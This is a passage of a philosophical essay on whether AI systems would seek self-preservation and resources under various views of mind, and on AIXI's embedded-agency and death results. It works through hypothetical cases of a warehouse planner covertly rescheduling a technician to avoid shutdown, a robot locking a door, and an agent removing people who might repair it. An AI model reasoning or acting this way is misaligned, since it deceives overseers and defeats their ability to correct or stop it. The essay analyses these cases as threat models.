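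But a necessity of that kind no longer holds if any of the three changes. Fourie himself suggests shortening planning horizons so that self-preservation and acquiring resources become less necessary, and the owner could remove the robot's need to go shopping by having pods delivered. Nobody can change the conditional fact that a year of coffee takes a year's supply, but the people who build and run a particular machine still decide whether it will go out and get that supply. They may decide that long tasks are worth the risk, and they will want to keep some instrumental behaviour anyway, such as charging the battery.

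### What Thomists deny

Some Thomists draw a more reassuring conclusion from the same metaphysics. Mind Matters (2019), a news site about natural and artificial intelligence, endorses Feser's view that a computer has no intelligence or meaning apart from its designers' intentions. It compares believing in real machine intelligence to hearing a voice on the telephone and thinking there is a mind inside the phone. But a telephone only relays what somebody says, whereas a chess engine produces moves that its programmers usually can't predict and plays better than nearly all of them.

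The objection relies on an ambiguity in saying that a purpose comes from outside. This can mean that somebody else gave the thing its purpose, or that the purpose still exists only in somebody else's mind. Both are true of Tarzan's hammock, because nothing in the vines would tend towards holding up a sleeper if he forgot about it. Only the first is true of the coffee robot, which would still bring the coffee if its owner died while it was fetching it.

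If a computer is like the hammock, Thomists and physicalists disagree little about machines. Both can say that a computer's powers come from its parts and the way people have put them together. They disagree about vines, oaks and human beings, which Thomists think have substantial forms. A Thomist engineer who studied the robot's program would make the same prediction about the door as a physicalist.

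David Oderberg gives a more precise account of what artefacts lack. According to Tugby's *Organic Powers* (2020), Oderberg thinks that only living things exercise "immanent" causation, which begins and ends in the agent and is for the agent's own sake, as when an animal digests its food. When the coffee robot charges its battery, the process begins and ends in the robot, but it is for the sake of the coffee, so on Oderberg's account the robot isn't acting for its own sake. Bostrom doesn't claim that it is, because he treats survival as a means to some other end. One can therefore accept Oderberg's account of living things and still expect the robot to keep its battery charged.

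Exactly where acting for one's own sake begins is also unclear. Oderberg accepts that evaporation and rain have functions in the self-sustaining water cycle, but denies that the cycle acts for its own sake, because only living things can flourish. Tugby replies that if "flourishing" just means doing well as a living thing, it can't explain what makes something alive. If it means something broader, the water cycle might flourish too, for instance when it returns to its normal rhythm after a drought. He considers the possibility that there is no sharp boundary, and warns against ruling out the possibility that an AI agent designed by people could be alive. Such an agent might have its own reasons to survive, in addition to the instrumental ones.

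The Respectable Thomist's *Mind-like Machinery and Godlike Mind* argues against the fear that AI will destroy humanity. For Thomists, the intellect comes before the will, because we can't want something unless we first know it in some way. On this view, films about murderous machines assume the opposite, that desires come first and reason only calculates how to satisfy them. The essay maintains that no machine can have a genuine intellect, but that if one did, it would see more clearly than we do that exterminating people is evil.

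This reassurance applies only to a machine that the essay says is impossible. If machines can't have genuine intellects, then the ones we build will not see that anything is evil. The most capable of them may be engines that find efficient means to an end somebody has set, which the essay says films wrongly portray as intelligence. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean very nearly this ability. The half of the argument about a machine with genuine insight is a version of the view that moral facts motivate anyone who understands them, and it faces the same difficulties.

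Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* argues that we must answer a metaphysical question before we can establish that AI has genuine intelligence. Even if that is so, the existence claim doesn't require genuine intelligence. A Thomist can accept it if "goal" includes ends that people have imposed, and the pursuit claim needs the same rewording. The usefulness claim holds if we replace "final goal" with "imposed end", because processors help to compute pi no matter who wanted the digits. The catastrophe claim still needs its own argument, but denying that machines have intellect removes one reason to doubt it, the hope that a very intelligent machine would discover morality for itself.

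### Goals as powers

One can take purposes as seriously as Aristotle did and still think that some machines have goals. Tugby defends this kind of view in *Teleology*, starting with the functions of parts. On Cummins's account, any contribution a part makes to what a larger system does is a function, which gives parts too many functions. A beating heart makes the circulatory system noisy, but that isn't what the heart is for. We could require a part to contribute to a function of the larger system, but then we have to ask what gives that system its function, and the same question comes up at every level.

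Cummins ended the regress by saying that functions depend on the analyst's interests. Tugby thinks this makes functions depend too much on observers, and he ends the regress with goals, as Boorse did. On this account, a function doesn't require a history of selection. Sea turtles dig holes for their eggs with their flippers, and digging seems to be a function of the flippers even if natural selection didn't favour them for it.

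Tugby's account also suggests that Fourie was too quick to put AI systems in the same class as beds. A coat peg has a function because people use it for their own goals, but it is too simple to have a goal itself. A thermostat or a homing missile does have a goal, which may differ from the one its designers intended. Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out in 1950 that a weapon could persistently home in on the wrong targets. If we knew only the goal its designers intended, we could call the weapon defective but not predict where it would strike.

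On Tugby's account, a missile has a goal, even if it misses, because things have real powers, each directed at some result. Salt has the power to dissolve in water even if it never gets wet. In the same way, a missile in storage already has the power to seek and destroy a target. Its goal is the result this power is directed at, and the power counts as goal-directed because the missile's behaviour is plastic and persistent.

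Tugby regards this directedness as a basic feature of the world that a purely mechanical description can't replace. He also has to explain how a power can be directed at an event that never happens, and he prefers to say that it is directed at a type of event, which exists as an abstract entity even if no event of that type ever occurs. Many physicalists would object to such entities. Yet Tugby doesn't need substantial forms, and he attributes goals to quite ordinary machines. He and the Thomists both reject a purely mechanical picture but reach opposite answers about whether machines have goals, so rejecting that picture doesn't settle the question.

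Even if Tugby is right, the pursuit claim needs more than real goals. On the account of powers he adopts, a process directed at an end would reach it if nothing interrupted the process, but the process need not do anything to prevent interruptions. Dissolving salt, for example, doesn't stop you from pouring the water away. The coffee robot has a real goal on Tugby's theory, but it locks the door only because it can also plan.

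## Searle's objection and the question of physicalism

The philosopher John Searle would not have agreed that the coffee robot can plan. In *What Your Computer Can't Know*, his 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he argued that computers have no beliefs, desires or motives and therefore can't set out to destroy us.

The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that Searle treats a machine's computation as more like money, which depends on people's attitudes, than like mountains, which don't. In a passage quoted in *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite* (2017), he says that a person who adds 2 and 2 really computes, while a pocket calculator only goes through electrical changes that count as addition because we interpret them that way.

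His argument about danger then runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine could set out to destroy us only if it had a real motive.
2. Only a conscious being has real motives.
3. Computers are not conscious, and running a program does not make them so.
4. Therefore, no computer will set out to destroy us.

Searle had defended the claim about programs since 1980 with a thought experiment, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows instructions for answering Chinese messages. The answers convince Chinese speakers that the person knows the language, but the person doesn't understand a word of it. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough by itself for consciousness, or for intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be about things.

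A physicalist could accept Searle's whole argument, which doesn't rely on a soul. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) wrote that human beings are biological machines that think, and that for all we know people could make a thinking machine out of silicon chips. Answering a letter about his review in The New York Review of Books, he called consciousness a biological phenomenon that depends on the brain, and ultimately on physics and chemistry.

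### Harm that nobody intends

Searle found it easy to imagine a conscious programmer building robots to kill every human they recognised, but he thought it unrealistic that a machine would act on its own malice. Rob Bensinger replied in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. He points to cases in which neither the programmer nor the machine means any harm. In 2012, for example, faulty trading software made millions of automated trades that its programmers had not intended, costing the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes.

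MIRI also quotes Stuart Russell, whose main concern was machines' ability to make good decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". He pointed out that a system whose objective depends on only some of the things it controls will often push the rest to extremes. Suppose a planning machine runs a warehouse and has 100 units of electricity to divide between its robots and the heating for the night staff. Each unit given to the robots lets them ship ten more parcels, and the machine's objective counts only parcels. Its best plan gives the robots all 100 units and leaves the staff in the cold, even though the machine doesn't dislike them.

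Bostrom had tried to keep consciousness out of his argument. He described his definition of superintelligence as "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. In a footnote he disagreed with Searle about whether a machine could have true intentionality, but added that the answer seemed irrelevant to the book. According to MIRI, Searle mentions neither passage in his review.

Searle asked why appropriate behaviour isn't enough, and answered that it is enough for flying aircraft or winning at chess, but that a threat from malicious machines requires real malice. He also wrote that if an artificial brain's inner processes are wrong, its behaviour is irrelevant. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replied that this is backwards, because the danger lies in the behaviour. A self-driving car can run somebody over whether or not it is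 conscious, which is why Google put so much work into making its cars safe.

Searle's example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, supports Hibbard. Searle denied that Deep Blue literally played chess, because it wasn't conscious of anything. Bensinger imagines someone trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that could crush them. That person would care about which moves Deep Blue tends to make, not whether it counts as a chess player.

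### Replacing "motive" with something an engineer can measure

Searle's argument depends on what "motive" means. If a motive is something a being consciously feels, a computer without consciousness has no motives, but it might still carry out a plan that kills people. If having a motive only means selecting actions by their predicted effects, Searle needs to show that no unconscious system can do this, and chess engines are strong evidence that some can.

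Searle could object that prediction is no more intrinsic to a machine than computation is. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle 2002), a lecture written about ten years after the Chinese Room argument, he argued that on the standard definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. His reason was that some pattern in the movement of the wall's molecules matches the structure of the program, and a big enough wall would match any program. He allowed that a stricter definition, requiring the right causal relations between states, could probably exclude the wall. But he thought somebody would still have to interpret the states of any computer as symbols.

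We can describe the warehouse machine without interpreting anything as a symbol. For each action the machine could take, some electrical state inside it has a value. The values are generally higher for actions that would lead to more parcels leaving the building, and the machine performs the action with the highest value. If an engineer raises the value for another action far enough, the machine performs that action instead. The engineer can check all of this with a voltmeter and a count of the parcels. A wall doesn't fit this description, because no pattern in its molecules makes a forklift move.

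Searle accepted that thermostats and carburettors differ from computers because we define them by their physical effects, which is why nobody could make a carburettor out of pigeons. A planner, in the sense that the convergence argument needs, is also defined by its physical effects, and these are the same whether or not its internal states are "really" predictions.

Searle's distinction between simulating something and duplicating it leads to the same conclusion. A computer model of a heart doesn't pump blood, but an artificial heart does, because it duplicates the real heart's causal powers. A computer model of a planner doesn't ship parcels if it only runs on a screen, but it does once somebody connects it to forklifts. It then has the causal powers that matter here, even if it lacks those that produce consciousness.

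Searle's objection still bears on responsibility. If he is right about consciousness, it would be a mistake to blame the warehouse machine or expect it to feel remorse, and it might be a mistake to negotiate with it by appealing to its feelings. But none of the four claims requires machines to deserve blame.

### One warehouse under five views

Suppose the machine has to ship as many parcels as possible in the last ten days of the month. It ships 1,000 a day, but a technician plans to switch it off for two days to install an update, which would leave a total of 8,000. It could instead move her appointment in the company calendar to next month. If nobody notices, it ships 10,000. If somebody does, which happens one time in five, the company switches it off for five days, and it ships 5,000. The expected result of moving the appointment is

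$$0.8 \times 10{,}000 + 0.2 \times 5{,}000 = 9{,}000,$$

so the machine moves it. This is a small case of avoiding shutdown for instrumental reasons.

On a physicalist view, the physical facts determine everything about the machine, the technician and the calendar. Physicalists who disagree about whether the machine has a mind still agree about what happens to the appointment.

Interactionist dualists hold that the technician has a non-physical mind that affects her body, for example by making her hand reach for the switch. Even if the machine has no such mind, its circuits still assign a higher value to moving the appointment. If the technician's choices don't follow from the state of her brain, the machine couldn't determine from even a perfect brain scan whether she will check the calendar. But it could estimate how likely she is to check from how often she has done so before, as her colleagues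 do.

Epiphenomenalists think that physical events cause experiences but that experiences cause nothing physical. On this view, the machine would move the appointment whether it dreaded the update or felt nothing. That makes Searle's reassurance harder to sustain, because if a murderer's felt hatred doesn't move his hand, the absence of felt hatred can't be what makes a machine safe. Searle can avoid this conclusion because he thought that conscious states do affect behaviour, but he would then have to show that nothing else could have the same effects.

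An idealist can accept a restated version of the argument, even though idealism holds that there is at bottom no matter for the machine to acquire. The eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley held that physical objects are collections of ideas in minds, but he didn't think this made them any less reliable. If the power fails in an idealist's warehouse, parcels still stop leaving. Berkeley also thought that only minds are truly active and that God produces our ideas of objects in a regular order. On his view, the machine doesn't strictly do anything, so we would have to restate the existence and pursuit claims as the claim that when people experience a machine with this design, they will also experience its appointment moving to next month.

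Panpsychists may attribute some very simple experience to the electrons in the machine's chips. It doesn't follow that the machine as a whole has experiences, and explaining how small minds could combine into a larger one is a well-known difficulty for panpsychism. Most panpsychists leave the equations of physics as they are, so they should expect the same voltages and the same calendar entry as physicalists do.

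| View | What differs in the warehouse | Which claims change |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | Nothing | None |
| Interactionist dualism | The technician's mind affects her brain from outside physics | None, unless planning needs a non-physical mind, in which case the existence claim fails |
| Epiphenomenalism | Any feelings the machine has do nothing | None |
| Idealism | The warehouse is a stable pattern in experience | None fails, but existence and pursuit need rewording if only minds act |
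| Panpsychism | The chips may contain simple experiences | None |

The usefulness claim is the same in every row, because more parcels leave if the power stays on, whichever of the five views is true. The catastrophe claim still needs its own argument in every row. The table concerns which view is true, but a machine's beliefs about its own nature could affect its behaviour in a different way.

### Where physicalism gives support

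Physicalism does provide one reason to believe the existence claim. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) argues that the human brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to approximate its patterns of behaviour, and that such an emulation would be an artificial intelligence. He sets Searle's objection aside by measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour. He points out that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly conscious.

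The philosopher David Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, so he is not assuming physicalism. Epiphenomenalists and most panpsychists can agree with him that the brain works mechanically. He thinks the main remaining resistance comes from a strong Cartesian dualism, which holds that non-physical processes play a substantial part in producing behaviour and that nobody can emulate or create them. He finds little evidence for this view but doesn't regard the matter as settled.

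Even a dualist of this kind needs a further premise to conclude that machines can't think. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) considered the theological objection that thinking requires an immortal soul, which God has given to humans but not to animals or machines. Turing did not accept any of this, but he answered in theological terms. To him, the objection seemed to limit God's omnipotence, since God could surely give a soul to an elephant with a suitably improved brain. God could do the same for machines. The people who built them would be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates", and would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do.

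If Turing is right, the existence claim could be true even if thinking requires an immortal soul. But his reply shows only that God could give a machine a soul, and a believer may see no reason to think that God would. In *God, souls, and Turing*, Bringsjord (2010) argues that the objection is stronger than Turing and later writers have supposed.

The objection also applies to animals, which its supporters may not want. If animals can't think because they lack immortal souls, then a chimpanzee isn't thinking when it strips a twig to fish for termites. But it still picks an action that gets it food, and a machine that could do the same much better would be enough for the existence claim.

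### Whether planning needs something no machine can have

A dualist can object more directly that planning itself, not just consciousness or understanding, needs something no machine can have. This is the best non-physicalist reply to the convergence argument because it can't be answered by saying that only behaviour matters, since machines won't produce the behaviour if the objection is correct. The existence claim would then be false, and the pursuit claim would have no artificial agents to apply to. The usefulness claim would be unaffected, since electricity would still help anyone who could plan.

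The philosopher J. R. Lucas gave the best-known argument for such a limit in 1961. Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic contains a formula that amounts to "This formula is unprovable in the system." The system can't prove the formula, but we can see that it is true. Lucas held that every machine is a concrete version of some formal system, so for every machine there is a truth that we can see but the machine can't prove. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes this reasoning in order to reject it.

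Turing had already answered a similar argument by pointing out that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect has no such limits. He also noted that people often give wrong answers too, and that finding a question one machine gets wrong does not defeat all machines, since another might answer it correctly. Chalmers adds that an artificial intelligence need not be an ordinary computer. If the brain relies on unusual physical processes, as the physicist Roger Penrose thinks, engineers could perhaps build a device that uses them too. This answers Penrose, but a dualist can reply that engineers have no way of building with something non-physical.

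Suppose human beings have some special capacity *X*. If *X* doesn't affect which actions a system selects, machines can select the same actions without it. If it does, there should be tasks that systems without *X* can't perform. Lucas chose mathematics, so it is fair to look for such tasks there.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, went unproved for more than a century and a half. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after confirming that it proves the right statement and running it through several independent checkers. Rubinstein (2026),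 in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compile and that the theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Proving a theorem like this takes a good deal of means-end reasoning. Mathematicians prove a lemma because it helps them prove something else, so finding the right lemmas means finding useful subgoals. Nobody could dictate 17 million lines, so Claude must have found a great many of the steps itself, even if Alpöge's mind supplied the essential insight, as a dualist could say.

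Lucas's argument is compatible with the proof, because it was about truths that a given system can't prove, and this result follows from Lean's axioms. But if a machine can help to settle the Riemann hypothesis without *X*, it's hard to see why it should need *X* to reschedule a technician or raise money. The dualist has to name some other task that requires *X* and that is necessary for gaining power. Proving theorems doesn't show that a system models its own off switch, any more than playing chess does, so the proof supports the existence claim but not the pursuit claim.

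A dualist might instead say that what Claude does isn't really planning, however well it works. This is Searle's position, except that the dualist thinks planning requires a soul rather than a brain. The warehouse machine still moves the appointment, whether or not it is really planning.

### An impossibility argument from materialists

In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith attack the existence claim without appealing to anything non-physical. They call their position a version of "strict materialism" and argue that computers can only run mathematical models, that human intelligence and its surroundings are complex systems, and that nobody can model such systems adequately. They conclude that machines with general human-level intelligence are impossible.

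Their central concept is ergodicity. For an ergodic process *X*, the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories:

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T X(t)\,dt = \mathbb{E}[X].$$

Landgrebe and Smith use a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters to illustrate what happens when this fails. In each round, your wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average wealth of many gamblers grows by 5 per cent a round. But a typical gambler wins about as often as they lose, so their wealth changes by a factor of about $\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.95$ a round and shrinks towards zero. Similarly, they argue, a model that makes few errors on past data isn't guaranteed to stay accurate once the process that produced the data has changed.

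Non-ergodicity doesn't by itself defeat a planner, however. A gambler who stakes only a quarter of their wealth each round multiplies that wealth by either 1.125 or 0.9, so it typically grows by about 0.6 per cent a round. A simple program can work this out. Landgrebe and Smith say that the gamble doesn't generalise to real complex systems. They have a point, because its odds are known and never change, and the harder problem is planning in a world whose odds change in ways nobody foresaw.

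People face that problem too. Simon (2023), reviewing the pair's 2022 book, asks whether humans really cope with hurricanes and stock market crashes. If we do, we rely on flawed approximations, including computer models, which a machine could also use. If we don't, coping can't be a requirement for human-level intelligence. Simon also distinguishes copying a particular brain from building another system of the same general kind. We can simulate realistic hurricanes even though we can't predict exactly where a given one will come ashore.

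Landgrebe and Smith respond to one physicalist argument with more success. Some physicists think that a universal computer could simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this is a conjecture, and that using it would require measuring the starting state of around 10²⁶ interacting particles. This is a good reason not to expect a particle-by-particle copy of a brain. But evolution produced brains without a model of one, which is Chalmers's second argument for artificial intelligence. In *Sam Harris and the Myth of Machine Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith answer that people can't recreate the conditions of biological evolution. Developers don't try to recreate them, but train networks whose eventual workings they couldn't have written down, and the question is how far the results generalise.

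The pair's predictions have fared poorly here. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that no mathematical model could capture the behaviour in human dialogue, so no program could emulate it. Language models now hold long and varied conversations. In October 2026 the two wrote that machines won't cope with sequences of text that are absent from their training material. They cited evidence that AI companies' test scores are unreliable. OpenAI had audited 138 programming problems that a strong model didn't consistently solve, and found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Several models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came six weeks later, and Claude can't have memorised it, because no proof existed before then.

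Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules, unlike economies and wars. That reply would narrow their argument to a claim about how well machines can act over long periods in settings without such rules. The narrower argument could still count against the catastrophe claim, since disempowering humanity would mean predicting how billions of people will respond. But even if a machine's model of society were inadequate, it would only have to be better than its opponents' models.

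They also say that AI will never develop a will, because nobody can model the will mathematically. The warehouse machine works without a will, and its designers only had to model parcels and calendars.

### Worlds in which power would be useless

So far, denying physicalism has left the usefulness claim alone. To find out what that claim does require, we can look for worlds in which it is false. Let *r* be the resources an agent has, *r′* some larger amount, and *G* its goal. Extra resources are useful to it if

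$$\max_a P(G \mid a, r') > \max_a P(G \mid a, r).$$

In a world ruled by fate, where the same number of parcels leaves whatever anyone does, neither the action nor the resources affect the probability of *G*, and the two sides are equal. The seventeenth-century philosopher Nicolas Malebranche thought that God is the only true cause but acts by general laws. On his view, though, parcels would still leave when the power was on and stay put when it was off. The usefulness claim requires outcomes to depend on actions in some regular way, but it doesn't require the agent to be their ultimate cause.

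The two sides are also equal in a world where having a goal is enough to achieve it. If parcels arrived as soon as the warehouse machine had the goal of delivering them, the probability of delivery would be 1 with or without forklifts, and once they had arrived, the machine's survival would no longer serve its goal. The equality holds only if goals never conflict. If a second machine had the goal of keeping the same parcels where they were, at least one of the two goals would fail, and each machine would have a reason to stop the other from having its goal.

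Means might instead be necessary but never scarce. The warehouse machine needs air to cool its processors, but it has no reason to stockpile it, because there is always more than enough. If every resource were like this, gathering resources would be pointless for any agent whose goal takes a limited amount. Survival would still help, since something has to use the resources. A machine whose goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible could always use more processors, so gathering them would be pointless only if the supply were endless and immediately available.

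Survival is useful to an agent only if switching off its hardware would stop it from acting. If the warehouse machine had a spirit that went on moving parcels after somebody scrapped its processors, it would have no reason to protect them. A dualist could believe in such a spirit, but believing in non-physical minds isn't enough. The spirit would also have to move physical objects without a body, and few dualists think the dead can do that.

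Most dualists, idealists and panpsychists think that food runs out and work takes tools, so they have the same grounds as physicalists for accepting the usefulness claim. Physicalism also doesn't rule out the exceptions, since a wholly physical world might contain a single robot with one modest goal and more electricity than it could ever use.

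## AIXI, an agent that does not count itself as part of the world

Electricity would help the warehouse machine ship parcels even if the machine's model of the world left out the fact that it ran on electricity. Whether the machine would try to secure its supply depends on whether it connects its own future choices with any object that somebody could damage. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, does not make this connection. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed the theory behind it in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*.

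### A player outside the game

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent, AIXI, and its environment as two separate machines that exchange messages. At each step the agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. Each machine has a private workspace that the other can't reach. AIXI doesn't know which environment it faces, so it considers every environment that a computer program could produce and gives shorter programs more weight, with each extra bit halving a program's weight.

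Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write AIXI's choice of action at step *k* as

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The last sum covers every program *q* that outputs the observations *o* and rewards *r* when it runs on a universal computer *U* with the actions *a* as input. It weights each program by its length ℓ(*q*). The rest of the formula adds up the rewards along each possible future until the final step *m*, on the assumption that AIXI will pick the best action at every step.

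No computer could carry out this calculation exactly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment.

Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to Alexei, a man playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He may wonder which game he is playing, but he never has to think about his own brain, because it isn't in the game. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls the original AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" for this reason. Dualism in this sense describes how an agent represents its situation, and AIXI would do so in the same way even in a wholly physical universe.

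### The anvil problem

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that AIXI, and a version of it with limited computing time, would sooner or later "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". According to *Anvil Problem*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, his reason was that such agents can't conceive of an outside event changing how they compute. This is because every "max" in AIXI's formula stands for a future choice that AIXI assumes it will make, and no term represents the possibility that something else will determine the action or that there will be no action at all.

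*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives a milder example, in which a robot cleans up after a nuclear accident and radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory, making it misbehave. A robot that reasoned like AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, planning to behave properly each time, because it plans its future actions but never predicts them.

An approximation of AIXI on a real computer might also fail to predict that more processors would help it. Such an agent might therefore not pursue two of Bostrom's five instrumental goals, self-preservation and cognitive enhancement, even if it were very good at everything else.

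However, people who believe they have a non-physical mind still avoid falling anvils, because they expect an anvil to hurt them and deprive them of the use of their body. AIXI could likewise learn to protect a camera or a robot arm, because losing either would leave it with worse observations or fewer effective actions. The gap in its picture of the world concerns only the object that computes its choices, not the rest of its body.

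*The Problem with AIXI* discusses a way to close the gap by training. Engineers could tamper with the agent's hardware in barely safe ways, for instance by sticking a magnet to a fuse and letting the agent notice that its right arm slows down. After enough of these lessons, the agent might have an accurate model of its own machinery. But trial and error works badly when a single act can be fatal, because the agent can't learn from a trial that destroys it.

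### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found that AIXI's mathematics already contains something like death. Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing output, so its probabilities for its next observation can add up to less than 1. Such an assignment of probabilities is called a semimeasure. For example, after some action AIXI might give one observation a probability of 0.6, another 0.3, and all others 0. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it will die, meaning that it will receive no more observations and take no more actions.

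They then prove that a reward-maximising agent treats this kind of death exactly like a state it can never leave, where the reward is always zero. Nobody has to program in the zero, because futures without observations add nothing to the sum.

Because death has a value of 0, subtracting a constant from every reward can make the agent seek death instead of avoiding it. Suppose that the agent gets a reward of 0.5 at every step while it lives. The paper defines value as a weighted average of future rewards, with weights that add up to 1, so living for ever is worth 0.5 and the agent avoids dying at once, which is worth 0. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, living for ever is worth −0.5, and the agent seeks death because dying is still worth 0.

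Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally changes nothing about what an agent prefers, just as a teacher who takes five marks off every pupil doesn't change who came top. Here it matters because the subtraction doesn't reach the dead. Consider an option that kills the agent immediately with probability *d* and otherwise brings a steady reward *r*. If we subtract *c* from every reward, the option's value becomes

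$$(1-d)(r-c) = (1-d)\,r - c + cd.$$

The term −*c* is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. The term *cd* is equivalent to a reward of *c* for dying. With *c* equal to 1, the agent behaves as though its original rewards were unchanged but being dead gave it a reward of 1 at every step, twice what it gets for living.

Martin and colleagues prove the general results for a variant of AIXI that knows its environment from the start. This agent avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative and some other option has a value above zero, but it takes any action that is certain to kill it if its rewards are always negative.

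Whether these agents preserve themselves depends on where the designer sets their rewards relative to zero, the reward that death brings, so self-preservation is not a default that comes with intelligence or even with maximising reward. The result applies less directly to goals about the state of the world, such as the pi machine's, because a successor could still serve those goals after the machine is destroyed, whereas AIXI receives rewards only while it exists. Tarsney's argument that survival adds options also fails for an agent with only negative rewards, because the agent can't get death's zero reward by surviving and doing nothing.

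Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safeguard, by building an agent that destroys itself once it is competent enough. They admit that such an agent would be dangerous in other ways. One danger is that it would want to stay dead. If there is a one in five chance that somebody will repair it and return it to a steady reward of −0.5, then, ignoring the delay, dying is worth −0.1 instead of 0. The agent could do better by making repair impossible, perhaps by getting rid of the people who might attempt it, so power can be useful even to an agent that wants to die.

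### Learning from having survived

The semimeasure softens the anvil problem because AIXI, even without a concept of itself, can consider a program in which its observations end when the anvil lands. But it may give that possibility too little weight. Suppose the shortest program with the rule "observations stop if that box is crushed" is 20 bits longer than a program that fits the agent's experience equally well without that rule. The longer program starts out about a million times less likely than the shorter one, and nothing the agent observes before the anvil falls need change that ratio. If AIXI expects a steady reward of 0.5 without the experiment, it will drop the anvil for any expected gain in reward above roughly half a millionth. Lessons with magnets and fuses could help by making programs with such a rule shorter relative to the rest.

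Experience can also make the agent overconfident. Suppose it gives equal probability to a risky environment that kills it one time in ten at each step and to one that is otherwise the same but perfectly safe. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the risky environment by 0.9. After 20 steps the probability that the environment is risky has fallen from 50 per cent to

$$\frac{0.9^{20}}{1 + 0.9^{20}} \approx 11 \text{ per cent},$$

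even if the environment is in fact risky. The only event that could correct the agent is its death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying tends to zero on the path it actually follows, however dangerous that path is.

They also describe an exception. If an agent can either stay safely where it is or jump off a cliff, and it always stays, the two hypotheses predict the same observations. The agent then learns nothing about the cliff and can go on believing that jumping would kill it. So an agent of this kind would remain careful about dangers it had always avoided but grow careless about those it had survived by luck. If its operators had often come close to switching it off but had never done so, it might stop guarding the switch.

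### What a self-model has to contain

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, an "embedded" agent, who is inside the world she is trying to change. An embedded agent has no fixed channels separating it from its environment. It is smaller than that environment, so it can't hold a complete model of it. It can think about and improve itself, and it is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it. Any machine we could build is embedded in this sense, even if it believes it isn't.

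Emmy's situation makes it hard even to define a choice. Suppose she can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and knows herself well enough to be certain she will take the $5. She then gives taking the $10 a probability of zero, so the standard formula for what would happen if she took it divides zero by zero. A robot certain that it would leave the kitchen door open would have the same trouble predicting what locking the door would achieve. Real machines avoid this by comparing their options before they know what they will do, but Demski and Garrabrant regard a general theory as an open problem.

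Self-protection requires much less than a complete theory. Let *H* be the event that an agent's hardware keeps working, and *G* the achievement of its goal. If locking the door affects the goal only by protecting the hardware, the gain from locking it is

$$\big[P(H \mid \text{lock}) - P(H \mid \text{open})\big] \times \big[P(G \mid H) - P(G \mid \text{not } H)\big].$$

For the coffee robot, this gain is (0.99 − 0.90) × (0.95 − 0), or about 8.6 percentage points. A robot that thought it would keep fetching coffee whatever happened to its hardware would replace the last zero with 0.95 and see no gain. If it thought there was a one in ten chance that it depended on the hardware, the gain would be just under one percentage point, which might still justify a little effort.

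The robot therefore needs three beliefs: which objects its future actions depend on, that something it can do now would affect whether those objects keep working, and that its goal would be less well achieved without those future actions. Demski and Garrabrant describe a proposal under which an agent would hold the first belief as a "bridging hypothesis", which connects what it knows about itself by introspection to part of its model of the physical world. The chess engine that ignores its plug has no such hypothesis.

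These beliefs don't amount to physicalism. Suppose the warehouse machine runs on server A, in a basement with an identical server B.

| | Thinks its future actions depend on server A | Thinks they don't |
|---|---|---|
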